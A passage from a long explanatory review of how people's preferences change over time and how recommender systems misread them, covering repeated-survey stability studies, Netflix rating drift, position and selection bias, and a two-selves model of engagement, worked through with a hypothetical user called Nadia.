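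Of the 160 participants, 159 were aged 18 to 39, and 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, a field that includes comparing language models' responses for pay. They may be better than most people at using rating scales, or more used to getting through them quickly. The 17.5% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how often planned events caused large changes in several of these people's preferences within two weeks. The criterion excludes smaller changes and large changes in only one preference.

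### Opinions, risk and generosity over years

Political scientists faced the same problem much earlier. Philip Converse studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that answers to some questions correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. In the three-session calculation, random error produces this pattern when opinions do not change. Converse argued in 1964 that many people had no settled opinion on these questions and in effect answered at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the randomness came from vague questions, and that people's underlying opinions were fairly stable. Correlations alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because someone without an opinion and someone guessing what the question means can give equally erratic answers.

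Economists have mostly studied three broader preferences. Risk preference is how much uncertainty people will accept for a higher average payoff, time preference is how much they value money now over money later, and social preferences include generosity and trust. Participants in experiments usually reveal these preferences by choosing between real sums of money, while survey respondents describe themselves or say what they would do.

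In *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, Chuang and Schechter (2015) followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Their survey answers about social preferences were quite stable, but their choices in experiments showed little stability for risk, time or social preferences. For risk aversion, the correlations over time were close to zero. The contrast within social preferences is the most informative result because it compares two measures of the same people over the same years. If people's generosity had changed a great deal, their survey answers should have changed too, so the experiments may have been too noisy, or may have measured how people reacted to one unfamiliar game on one day. But stable survey answers are not necessarily accurate, since someone who likes to appear generous may exaggerate by the same amount every time.

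*Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) found nearly the opposite. It tested two choice tasks and reported high reliability and individual results that were "remarkably stable over time". So the Paraguayan results do not show that people's choices in experiments are always unstable. A task may work well with one group and badly with another, particularly if some participants find it confusing.

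Studies also use "stable" to mean different things. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, followed a panel over three waves between 2013 and 2015 and found very high aggregate stability in six survey measures. But a group's average can stay the same while its members change, for example if half become one point more cautious and half become one point less cautious. An insurer predicting total demand could rely on that average, but a personalised system needs data on whether each person's preferences have changed.

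In *Are risk preferences stable?*, stability means agreement between two measures of risk preferences. Participants took part in an experiment with real money and answered survey questions about hypothetical gambles, and for most of them the two measures disagreed. Such a disagreement can occur without any change over time, as with the bets and prices in the preference-reversal experiments.

### Correcting for error by measuring twice

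In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) replicated three classic experiments using repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. The students' answers affected how much they were paid. Accounting for random measurement error substantially changed the results.

The basic correction uses two measurements of the same preference from one sitting. Suppose that researchers ask two similar questions about risk, and the answers correlate at 0.30. If the random errors in the two answers are unrelated, the reliability of each is 0.30. Now suppose that the same questions, asked five years apart, correlate at only 0.15. The observed correlation is reliability multiplied by stability, so:

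stability = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50

In this invented example, people's attitudes to risk are moderately stable over five years, but the raw correlation makes them look almost unrelated. Correcting for measurement error also increases the uncertainty. If the 95% interval for the raw correlation is 0.05 to 0.25, the interval for stability is 0.17 to 0.83, even before allowing for uncertainty about the reliability.

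When two questions are asked in one sitting, the same mood affects both answers, so the method treats the effect of mood as part of the preference. Measuring someone's usual attitude to risk would require spreading the questions over several days. Correcting for measurement error also leaves a correlation of zero unchanged. If the task was reliable, a zero correlation means that people's relative positions changed completely. If its reliability was also near zero, the task shows nothing about stability, because dividing zero by zero has no answer. Interpreting the Paraguayan experiments therefore requires knowing how consistently people chose within a single session as well as how their choices compared years later.

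### Forecasting one's own preferences

If people could predict how their tastes would change, a system could simply ask them. Li and colleagues had participants forecast their own ratings at two-week intervals up to the end of the study. They did this partly to allow a test of projection bias, a term that the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin introduced for people's tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. In its simplest form:

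forecast = (1 − α) × future preference + α × current preference

Here α is the strength of the bias, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast of no change. If Nadia's liking for crowded places is 6 now and will be 4 after three months of commuting, she would forecast 5 with an α of 0.5.

Projection bias should make people forecast less change than their later ratings show, but random error in the ratings can produce the same gap. Suppose that Nadia's liking for crowds stays at 5 and that she correctly forecasts no change. If her ratings have a random error of 0.8 points, any two of them will differ by about 0.9 points on average. A researcher who compared the size of her forecast change with the size of the change in her ratings would wrongly conclude that she had underestimated how much she would change. Averaging the signed changes of many people who had the same kind of experience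 is safer, because the random errors then cancel. If new commuters forecast an average fall of one point and their ratings fall by two, random error is an unlikely explanation.

Over longer periods, most of the evidence relies on people's memories. In a 2013 study by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either reported how much they had changed over the past decade or predicted how much they would change over the next one. At all ages, people reported more past change than others predicted for the future, which the researchers called the "end of history illusion". People may well underestimate how much they will change, but they may also exaggerate how much they have already changed, and either mistake would create the gap. The 13-week dataset avoids relying on memory because forecasts can be compared with later ratings, but it covers only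 a small fraction of a decade.

### Variation within a person and between people

People can have stable tastes and still answer differently from one day to the next. Psychologists call a person's usual level of a characteristic a trait and their level on a particular occasion a state. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to 1,667 Reddit users. They took three posts by each user, each from a different community, and had a language model complete psychological questionnaires for each post as if it had written the post. This produced scores for 26 characteristics, covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The scores are a model's guesses from text rather than stated preferences, but an assistant that builds a profile from conversation makes similar guesses.

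Harry and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation lay between people:

between-person share = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people + error variance)

They got 26% to 28%, depending on how they processed the text, and attributed the other 72% to 74% to states. The formula does not justify attributing the whole remainder to states, because it includes measurement error as well as real differences between occasions.

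The 26% is also too high. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reanalysed the same posts, corrected for the small number per person, and found an average between-person share of 1.3% for five major personality traits. If every score were a random number with a variance of 1, the average of three scores per person would have a variance of 1/3. Treating that variance as real differences between people would give a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. Harry and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate was inflated for this reason and called it an upper bound, but it is only about one percentage point higher than random numbers would give. This inflation would also explain why all 26 characteristics had nearly the same share, which they had offered as evidence against noise.

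The other 99% does not necessarily consist of states. Harry and colleagues processed each post in two ways, and the two scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06. They point out that the overall profiles agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.71 across the 26 scores for a post. But much of that agreement could arise because some characteristics get high scores in almost every post, which would make the profiles of unrelated posts look alike too. The scores do contain some signal, since posts in a community for people with suicidal thoughts showed higher neuroticism, as the researchers had predicted. However, the two methods agree too little on individual characteristics to show how much of the variation within people is real.

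Better measurements put the share between people higher. According to Harry and colleagues, the psychologist William Fleeson's studies of everyday behaviour typically found that 20% to 40% of the variation in personality traits lay between people. Even a share of 30% is compatible with very stable averages. If a single occasion has a between-person share of s, and the variation within people is unrelated from one occasion to the next, the share for an average of k occasions is:

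k × s / (1 + (k − 1) × s)

If the between-person share is 30% for a single occasion, it rises to 86% for the average of 14 occasions. Two weeks of evening choices would therefore be a good guide to what Nadia usually likes, while one evening's choice would be a poor one. If the share is only 1.3% for a single post, a system would need to average about 76 posts to reach even 50%. Knowing Nadia's average is not enough for an assistant to choose tonight's film, because what she wants tonight may be far from that average.

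### How long a recorded preference stays useful

Nadia's tastes have little time to change in two weeks, so if she gives a different answer about spicy food, error or circumstance is the more likely explanation, unless she mentions a reason such as a stomach illness. A system should usually average the two answers rather than replace the old one. If the answers are several years apart, it should give the newer one more weight.

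The 13-week ratings cannot show how quickly that weight should shift. Suppose the true stability of a taste is 0.99 from one survey to the next. Over the study's six intervals it would fall to 0.94, a change that random error could easily hide. If changes kept accumulating at that rate, stability would be 0.77 after a year, 0.35 after four years and 0.07 after ten. The survey answers on social preferences in Paraguay did not become less stable at that rate, so broad attitudes such as generosity probably change more slowly, or drift and then return to a person's usual level. None of these studies followed tastes in food, films or crowds for a decade, and we have no strong reason to expect them to behave like generosity.

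People's stated attitudes to risk may depend more on how they are asked than on when. A financial assistant that inferred Nadia's risk tolerance from a few choices between small bets could misjudge how much risk she would accept with her pension, even on the same afternoon. It would do better to ask about the pension directly, in more than one way, and to ask again before she makes a large decision.

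## What behaviour logs show, and how they distort it

Repeatedly asking people about their preferences is slow and expensive, so most services rely on behaviour logs, which are dated records of what each person clicked, played, rated, bought or scrolled past. Logs cover far more people than any survey and can run for years, which can help researchers study how tastes change. But each entry also depends on what the service offered that day, where the item appeared on the page and who was using the account.

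### Drift in six years of Netflix ratings

Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings for its prize contest. They came from about half a million customers and covered 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used them to build a model in which rating habits, films' reputations and people's tastes could all change with time. The model starts from a prediction that ignores personal taste:

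predicted rating = overall average + user's deviation + film's deviation

If the overall average is 3.6 stars, and if Nadia usually rates 0.2 below it and a film usually gets 0.4 above it, Nadia's predicted rating for the film is 3.8.

Koren then let these deviations depend on the date. Each film got a new value about every ten weeks, because films go in and out of fashion slowly. Each user's average could drift steadily in one direction and also take a separate value on each day, because Koren had noticed that the ratings a person gives in one day tend to cluster around a single number. He also let users differ in how strongly they respond to a film's general reputation, since some people use the whole scale and others rarely leave the middle. This response could vary by day too. He tested each version on ratings that the same users gave later.

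| What can change with time | Error in stars | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 | |
| Films' averages | 0.9771 | 0.0028 |
| Also users' averages, steadily | 0.9731 | 0.0040 |
| Also users' averages, day by day | 0.9605 | 0.0126 |
| Also how widely users spread their ratings | 0.9555 | 0.0050 |

Day-by-day variation accounts for about half of the total reduction, and changes in users' rating levels and spread together account for nearly nine-tenths. These shares would differ somewhat if Koren had added the parts in another order. None of the reduction reflects changes in taste for one kind of film over another, because this version of the model doesn't include such tastes. Its error is still close to the 0.9514 of Netflix's own recommender at the time. Changes in how people use the rating scale don't explain all of the reduction either. Nadia's average, for example,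 may rise because she has become more generous or because she has got better at choosing films.

Most of these changes would not alter Nadia's recommendations directly, because they move all her predictions up or down together. Koren models them because they hide more lasting effects. If Nadia gives a musical three stars on a day when she gives everything three stars, the rating is weak evidence that she dislikes musicals.

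The full model adds matrix factorisation, which represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, and also lets those numbers change over time. With 50 numbers per user, the error was 0.8824, compared with 0.8952 for a similar model with no change over time. Across lists of 10 to 200 numbers, allowing for change reduced the error by 0.011 to 0.016 stars, a large gain by the standards of the contest. A version that allowed for change and used 10 numbers per user had a lower error than plain matrix factorisation with 200.

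It is unclear how much of the gain came from changing tastes, because Koren did not report a version with changing averages and fixed tastes. The changing averages may have produced most of the gain. Even if changing tastes produced all of it, modelling them reduced the error by less than 2%. Tastes could still have changed more than this suggests, since customers gave ratings on only about 40 different days on average, which is little evidence for tracking dozens of numbers, and Koren calls changes in taste the hardest to capture.

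A change in ratings could easily be mistaken for a change in taste. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren found the same jump among people who had joined earlier, so less critical new customers could not fully explain it. Netflix might have got better at matching people with films, or it might have changed the labels next to the stars, so that five stars came to mean "loved it" instead of "superb". To compare them, Koren split the model's predictions into the part that comes from averages and the part that comes from the match between a person and a film. The match started to improve in early 2004 and kept improving, which is consistent with better recommendations. The averages made a single, smaller jump at about the same time, which suggests a shift in the rating scale, though Koren could not identify its cause. A customer whose tastes never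 changed could have given higher ratings for both reasons.

To account for drifting tastes, Koren tried giving old ratings less weight, at several rates of decay, but the predictions were best with no decay because an old rating also contains information about films. If Nadia gave two samurai films five stars in the same week of 2001, the films probably appeal to the same people, even if she has since lost interest in them. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, other researchers had noticed changes over time in the Netflix data but had trouble using them.

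Koren's second model learned about films from every rating equally, but a rating's influence on predictions for the same person faded with time, at a rate fitted to that person. Together with averages that changed over time, this lowered the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. So the failure of simple decay does not show that tastes are stable.

Koren also looked for weekly and seasonal patterns, and found none that helped much with prediction. But Netflix's customers rented DVDs by post at the time, and may have waited until Monday to rate a film they watched on Friday. Other services may show different patterns. Zafari and colleagues could switch the changing parts of their model on and off separately, and found that which parts drifted depended heavily on the dataset.

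### How selection makes interests look stable

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset that covers a much shorter period in more detail. It is a test for personal assistants, built from more than a million social media events from 200 users over 30 days. About 64% of the events are posts that a user skipped. The researchers traced how much each user engaged with each category of content over the month and analysed 1,554 "sustained" trajectories. In 77% of them the interest was reinforced, as the user kept returning to the category. In 13% it was diminishing, in 8% emerging, and in 1% a short burst.

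These shares cover only interests that lasted long enough to count as sustained, so they can make it look as if most interests are stable even when most are not. In the invented example below, 30% of 1,000 interests last all month. A rule that requires activity over several weeks keeps nearly all of those, half of the ones that fade or emerge during the month, and almost none of the short-lived bursts.

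| Invented interests | Before selection | After selection | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts all month | 300 | 290 | 77% |
| Fades | 100 | 50 | 13% |
| Emerges | 60 | 30 | 8% |
| Short burst | 540 | 5 | 1% |

The final column matches the published shares, although seven in ten of the original interests did not last. Other starting numbers and rules would produce the same shares, so the published shares cannot show how common lasting interests are.

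The benchmark's rules for building user profiles also favour repetition. An interest counts as a long-term preference after about 20 explicit actions, such as likes, or about 100 implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end. An interest that lasted five days would need about 20 implicit actions a day to qualify. Short-term interests have a much lower threshold. Jiang and colleagues had good reason to set the long-term threshold high, since a single click or skip is weak evidence of a preference.

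Each of the 200 users is also a composite of about ten people with overlapping interests. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools these people's histories and draws the synthetic user's events from the pool. If one of the ten gives up baking and the other nine carry on, a synthetic user whose events are drawn evenly from the pool loses only about a tenth of the baking events, so the interest still looks sustained.

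Chance can also make a stable interest look unstable. If someone's interest in gardening is constant and produces 12 events at random times in a month, there is a 7% chance that three or fewer fall in the second half, which would look like fading interest.

The 77% is therefore a poor guide to the chance that an assistant's note about Nadia will be correct next month. It is an even worse guide to next year, because a slow change in taste would hardly show within 30 days.

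### Are people who change harder to predict?

If a drift score measures changes in taste, recommenders should generally do worse on people with high scores, because their past choices predict their later ones less well. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) reports results that can test this, based on Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing by 99,355 people. Its drift score averages three measures: how much the mix of product categories changes from one month to the next, how much a person's average rating varies between months, and what share of the items are new to that person. Bae called the top quarter of users high-drift and the bottom quarter low-drift. The table shows how often each of four systems' top ten, chosen from 1,000 candidates, included an item the person later reviewed.

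| System | Low drift | Medium drift | High drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 8.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| DuoRec | 4.9% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| UniSRec | 12.9% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| MEMOIR | 12.4% | 9.7% | 10.8% |

SASRec and DuoRec, which learn about products only from who reviewed them and in what order, did best on the high-drift users. UniSRec and Bae's own system, MEMOIR, which also use text about the products, did best on the low-drift users and worst on those in the middle. This pattern doesn't support the idea that high-drift users are harder to predict in general, and Bae has no firm explanation for it.

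The score probably measures much more than taste. The typical user reviewed only new items every month, but people rarely buy the same headphones twice. The measure of category change is also high for people with varied but constant tastes. If someone likes five categories equally and reviews one randomly chosen item a month, the categories in neighbouring months will match one time in five, so the measure will average 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bae's average was 0.795. Bae concludes that preference change is pervasive, but sparse data from people with varied, unchanging tastes would give about the same figure.

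Tracking changes between months did not help MEMOIR much either. Removing the division into months lowered its ranking score by only 1.6%.

### Clicks depend on position

Even when people's preferences stay the same, a log can misrepresent them, partly because people click more on whatever is at the top of the page. In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and co-authors published an experiment in which they tracked people's eye movements during Google searches. For some participants, they secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the order of the first ten. People looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first one much more. Even after a swap, the top result got more clicks than its relevance explained.

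Position therefore works in at least two ways. People are less likely to see items further down the page, and they also trust the ranking and favour what it puts first. The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, is easiest to explain for seeing alone. It assumes that:

chance of a click = chance that the viewer sees the item × chance that a viewer who sees it clicks

The chance that the viewer sees the item is called its propensity. Dividing by it gives an estimate of how often people click on an item they have seen:

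corrected click rate = clicks / (displays × propensity)

Suppose a film service displays films A and B 100 times each. Film A is at the top of the page, where viewers have a 0.9 chance of seeing it, and gets 30 clicks. Film B is near the bottom, where the chance is 0.3, and gets 12. The raw click rates are 0.30 and 0.12, so A looks far more popular. Dividing clicks by the expected number of times each film was seen gives corrected rates of 30/90, or 0.33, for A and 12/30, or 0.40, for B, so the order reverses.

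The reversal depends on the propensities being right. If viewers actually have a 0.4 chance of seeing B, its corrected rate is 0.30 and A is ahead again. The two films tie at a propensity of 0.36, so a fairly small mistake can change which film the service promotes. Collecting more clicks would not reveal the mistake, because a wrong propensity is a systematic error.

The correction also magnifies random error. Each click on B counts as 3.3 clicks, including accidental ones. With 100 displays of each film, the difference of 0.07 between the corrected rates has a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large to show that B is better. With 10,000 displays of each and the same rates, the standard error would be 0.012, and B's lead would be clear.

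The problem is worst when the propensity is close to zero. Suppose 40% of viewers would click on a film if they saw it, but it is displayed in a position where they have only a 1% chance of seeing it. In 100 displays, it has a 67% chance of getting no clicks, which gives a corrected rate of zero, and a 27% chance of getting one click, which gives a corrected rate of 1.00. Two clicks give an impossible rate of 2.00. The estimates average 0.40 over many repetitions, but a single estimate is too noisy to use.

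Engineers often limit this scatter by setting a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, one click on the film would count as ten instead of 100. But the corrected rate would then average 0.04 instead of 0.40, so most of the systematic error would return. If the propensity is zero, there are no clicks to weight, and the service has to display the film or infer its appeal from similar ones.

A service can estimate propensities by moving items around at random. If the same films get a third as many clicks near the bottom as at the top, clicks near the bottom should count three times as much. This comparison also captures the effect of trust, as long as position changes every item's clicks by the same factor. That may not hold, since someone looking for a particular film will probably scroll down to find it, while someone browsing may stop at the first tolerable option. Random placement also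 gives some visitors a worse page.

### Ratings come from what people chose

Selection bias arises because people tend to choose films they expect to like. Suppose Nadia would give five stars to 20 films out of 100 and two stars to the other 80, for an average of 2.6. If she watches half of the films she would love and one in twenty of the others, the log contains ten ratings of five and four ratings of two, with an average of 4.1. If the service knows her chances of watching each kind of film, it can correct the bias by weighting. Counting each five-star rating as two films and each two-star rating as twenty restores the average of 2.6.

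The service usually doesn't know those chances. It knows where on the page it placed a film, but not how likely Nadia was to choose it, and that likelihood depends on the preference it is trying to measure. In 2016, Tobias Schnabel and co-authors tested a workaround in a mock coat shop. Online workers rated 24 coats they had chosen and 16 that the researchers had picked at random. A recommender trained on the self-chosen coats predicted the ratings of the random ones better when it weighted each rating by the inverse of its estimated chance of appearing in the data. The random ratings matter because a test on self-chosen coats would have the same bias as the training data.

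The Netflix ratings probably contain a similar effect. Older films received higher ratings, and Koren asked whether they were better films or were better matched to the people who watched them. To exclude the jump of early 2004, he used only films that had been in the data for at least 1,500 days, which left about 44 million ratings. The match between viewers and films kept rising with the film's age, but the films' averages did not. Koren suggests that people will try a new film even if it doesn't suit them but choose an old one more carefully. A service that took the ratings at face value would overestimate how much the average customer would enjoy its older films.

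A log depends on what the service chose to show as well as what the user chose. About 60% of Netflix's rentals came from its recommender, according to a 2008 article that Koren cites. If the recommender never suggested Iranian films to Nadia, their absence from her log would be weak evidence of her taste. Logs of skipped posts are more useful because they at least record that the service displayed something. An empty entry in a list of ratings could mean that Nadia rejected the film, has never heard of it, or loved it years ago on television.

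### Popularity and shared accounts

Popular items get more clicks partly because more people see them and partly because people treat popularity as a recommendation. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts separated popularity from quality in an experiment published in 2006. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download them. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to one of eight separate groups, in which people could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest varied widely. Downloads were also more unequal in these groups than among visitors who could not see the counts.

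Every group had the same songs, and visitors were assigned to groups at random, so the differences between groups mostly came from later visitors copying early downloads. A real service has only one history, so its logs show which song became the hit but not which others might have if the early downloads had been different.

Popularity also affects how well a recommender can measure individual tastes. A blockbuster has enough ratings for the system to learn who likes it. For a film with five ratings, the penalty on large numbers keeps the prediction close to the average, so Nadia's unusual liking for obscure films is harder to detect than her dislike of a famous one. Inverse propensity weighting can give rare films more influence, but it also amplifies the random errors in those five ratings.

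The log of a shared account may not describe any one person. Koren notes that many systems can't tell the members of a household apart, even though each has different tastes. If Nadia watches comedies and her brother watches horror films on the same account, the service may model the account holder as someone who likes both and recommend horror comedies, which neither of them enjoys. When her brother moves out, the horror viewing stops, which looks like a sudden change of taste in the log.

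Koren suggests that the day-by-day variation in his model may come from a change of rater, a person's mood, or the influence of one rating on the next. Accounting for this variation produced the largest single gain in the first table, but the ratings don't show how much of the variation came from one person and how much from several. Assuming that ratings given close together come from the same person helps, but the assumption fails when the family watches together. Separate profiles are more reliable if people remember to switch between them.

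### Long videos and viewing time

Video length distorts viewing time as a signal, whether a service rewards the number of seconds watched or the share of the video watched. In 2022, Ruohan Zhan and co-authors at the Chinese video service Kuaishou published a method that groups videos by length and trains a model to predict where a person's viewing time would fall among the viewing times for videos in the same group.

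An invented example shows how the measures can disagree.

| Video | Nadia watched | Share watched | Viewers she outlasted, among videos of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9 seconds | 90% | 30% |
| 3 minutes | 90 seconds | 50% | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 20% | 55% |

The longest video ranks first by seconds watched, the shortest by share watched, and the three-minute video by comparison with other viewers. The comparison with other viewers is the most sensible measure for most purposes. In this example, about 70% of viewers watch at least nine seconds of the ten-second clip, so Nadia's nine seconds don't indicate unusual interest.

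Comparing videos only within their own length group implicitly treats long and short videos as equally enjoyable on average. If people prefer the ten-minute videos, perhaps because their makers took more trouble, the comparison removes that difference along with the bias. Length biases viewing times, but people also care about it, and viewing times cannot show how much each effect contributes. The method also doesn't help with videos that people watch to the end and then regret.

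### When different causes leave the same trace

The biases described so far can change over time, which makes drift in a log hard to interpret. In a model by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), events that a recommender can't observe, such as a pregnancy or a major news story, change a person's preferences, which determine what the person clicks or buys. The model divides the log into short periods, treats preferences as stable within each one, and infers how they changed between periods. In a dataset of Amazon books, Wang and colleagues found that the categories people engaged with were less similar the further apart the periods were.

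Random error alone would not produce this pattern, because it does not accumulate. But catalogues, page designs and ranking algorithms also change over time, and their effects do accumulate. Researchers who apply the three-session method for repeated ratings to logs can separate lasting changes from random error, but they cannot identify what changed. The diagram used by Wang and colleagues has no separate term for what the service displayed, so a change in the display would look like a change in the person.

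Suppose horror films were 40 of the 100 films played on Nadia's account in the spring, but only 20 of 100 in the autumn. She may have lost interest in them. The service may have lost the rights to half of its horror films. Her brother may have moved out, or her parents may be staying with her. Engineers may have changed the ranking algorithm so that horror films appear further down the page. The log of plays would be the same in each case. Even a real change in taste might be a response to what the service had been recommending.

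A record of displays helps narrow down why viewing fell. If the service showed Nadia's account 400 horror posters in the spring and 200 in the autumn, and the account played one film for every ten posters both times, viewing probably fell because the service showed fewer posters. If plays per poster also fell, the service may have moved horror films to places where people are less likely to see them, and it would need to correct for position before drawing conclusions about her taste.

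A more reliable test is to reserve one place on the page for a film picked at random from a fixed set. Changes in the catalogue and the ranking algorithm would not affect which films appeared there, though a new page design could still affect how often people noticed them. A single user would see too few horror films there in a month to show much, so the test works better for large groups than for Nadia. If horror viewing fell there too, the service still could not tell without asking her whether her taste had changed, her brother had left or her parents had arrived.

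## When optimising an imperfect signal misleads, in theory

Even after a service has corrected its logs as well as it can, it has only estimates of what Nadia likes. When it recommends the film with the highest estimate, the consequences depend on what kind of error the estimates contain.

### Picking the highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose that Nadia would give each of ten films exactly 3.5 stars, and that the service's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will still be too high, averaging about 4.3, because the film at the top of the list usually has a large positive error. With 100 such films, the highest estimate would average about 4.75.

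The top film is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally reliable, because a higher estimate then always means that Nadia can be expected to like the film more. But the service should expect her to like the top film less than its estimate suggests.

The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are more reliable than others. Let scores be measured from an average of zero, so that a positive score means better than the average film. If real differences and random errors both follow bell curves, the best guess at a film's true value is:

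expected value = reliability × score

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls scores towards the average, more strongly the less reliable they are. If film A scores 2.0 with a reliability of 0.8 and film B scores 2.6 with a reliability of 0.5, their expected values are 1.6 and 1.3. Shrinkage therefore corrects the raw ranking, which puts B first.

Reliability often differs because some films have more ratings than others. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, film A would need 16 ratings to reach 0.8, and film B would need four to reach 0.5. Without shrinkage, films with few ratings tend to fill the top of the list because their scores vary the most. The penalty on large parameter values in matrix factorisation has a similar effect to shrinkage.

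Film A is the better bet, but if the real differences between films have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it is better than B is only 64%. Which film has the higher estimate also depends on the average the service shrinks towards. If B's director usually makes films with a true value of 1.0, and the reliability within that group is also 0.5, the best guess for B is 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.6, or 1.8, which puts it ahead of A again. A service that will make many more recommendations may also have reason to show B to a few people anyway, to find out how good it is.

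Shrinkage doesn't correct systematic error. If cliffhangers keep people watching series they don't much like, those series will have inflated scores that look reliable, and shrinkage will leave the scores almost unchanged.

### A model of a user with two selves

People sometimes keep watching content without wanting to, as with cliffhangers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022; later published in *Management Science*) models this problem mathematically. It compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest would rather the host took it away. The platform in the model wants to make its users happy and has no interest in advertising revenue, but it observes only what users do.

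Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a considered one that thinks ahead. They treat the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. The considered self decides whether to open the app. Each video then has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay.

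While the considered self is interested, each video is worth v to it on average. To watch each video, the user gives up W, the value of what they could be doing instead. After each video, the considered self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it, but the user still gives up W for each one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its "span".

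The user wants 1 / (1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then adds an average of p / (1 − p) unwanted videos, which cost W each. So if the user opens the app:

utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

engagement = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Wanted and unwanted videos both add to engagement, but the unwanted ones reduce utility. The considered self takes this into account when deciding whether to open the app. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user stays away, and both engagement and utility are zero.

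In one of the paper's examples, moreishness increases and everything else stays the same. The table shows the results for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness, p | Videos wanted | Unwanted videos | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | User stays away | | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tested increasingly moreish content would see engagement triple and then suddenly drop to zero. Engagement peaks exactly where the user gets no benefit from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, and they suggest it could explain why some heavy users go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts.

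### When engagement is a good guide

Removing moreish content is not always best, because content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Utility then rises from 4 to about 4.2 as p goes from 0 to 0.29. Beyond that point, the unwanted videos outweigh the extra enjoyment, and utility falls to zero at a p of 0.85. Engagement rises throughout, so it cannot be used to find where utility peaks.

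Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the most engaging content is not the content with the highest utility, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per video. A long span and low value can mislead a platform even if the user has no impulsive self. For example, a short tutorial with v = 3 and q = 0.5 keeps someone watching for two videos and gives a utility of 4. A padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 keeps them watching for five videos, because they need more videos to learn what they came to learn, but gives a utility of 2.5.

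Maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If p is never above a, and v is always within b of a typical value v₀, the most utility that users can lose is:

2b × (engagement with the best content) + a(v₀ + b) / (1 − a)

If a and b are both 0.05, the typical value is 3 and engagement with the best content is 2, the loss is at most 0.36, compared with a best utility of about 4. So, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, the most-viewed calculus tutorial might be the best one, even if the most-viewed celebrity gossip is not.

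The number of options on the page also matters. In an extension of the model, the user picks the next video from a set of thumbnails. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, a set of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one that does. More thumbnails also give the considered self a better choice, so removing them all would not help. Maximising engagement tends to produce too many thumbnails, although Kleinberg and colleagues constructed an exception in which two options gave more utility and less engagement than one.

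### Why a longer log does not help

The equations show that a platform cannot learn how moreish its content is from session lengths, however many sessions it records. With p at 0.75 and q at 0.5, the user watches an average of two wanted videos and three unwanted ones, and has a utility of 1. With the two probabilities swapped, the user watches an average of four wanted videos and one unwanted one, and has a utility of 7. The average session is five videos long in both cases, and each session length has the same probability in both, because a session's length is the sum of a wanted part and an unwanted part, and the swap only changes which is which.

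Other kinds of evidence can distinguish the moreish case from the swapped case. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session how satisfied they were. Sessions of ten videos have an average utility of −1.5 in the moreish case and 14.5 in the swapped case. The answers would have errors of their own, but a gap that large should be visible despite a lot of noise. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using the answers to find out where engagement is a good guide, and using behavioural data there.

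A platform can also insert a break, which gives the considered self a chance to leave. If a break after the first video always does this, half of users would leave at that point in the moreish case and a quarter in the swapped case, compared with one in eight in both cases without the break. Longer sessions alongside fewer visitors are also a warning sign. People's alternatives differ, so as content becomes more moreish, those with the best alternatives stop visiting while the rest stay for longer.

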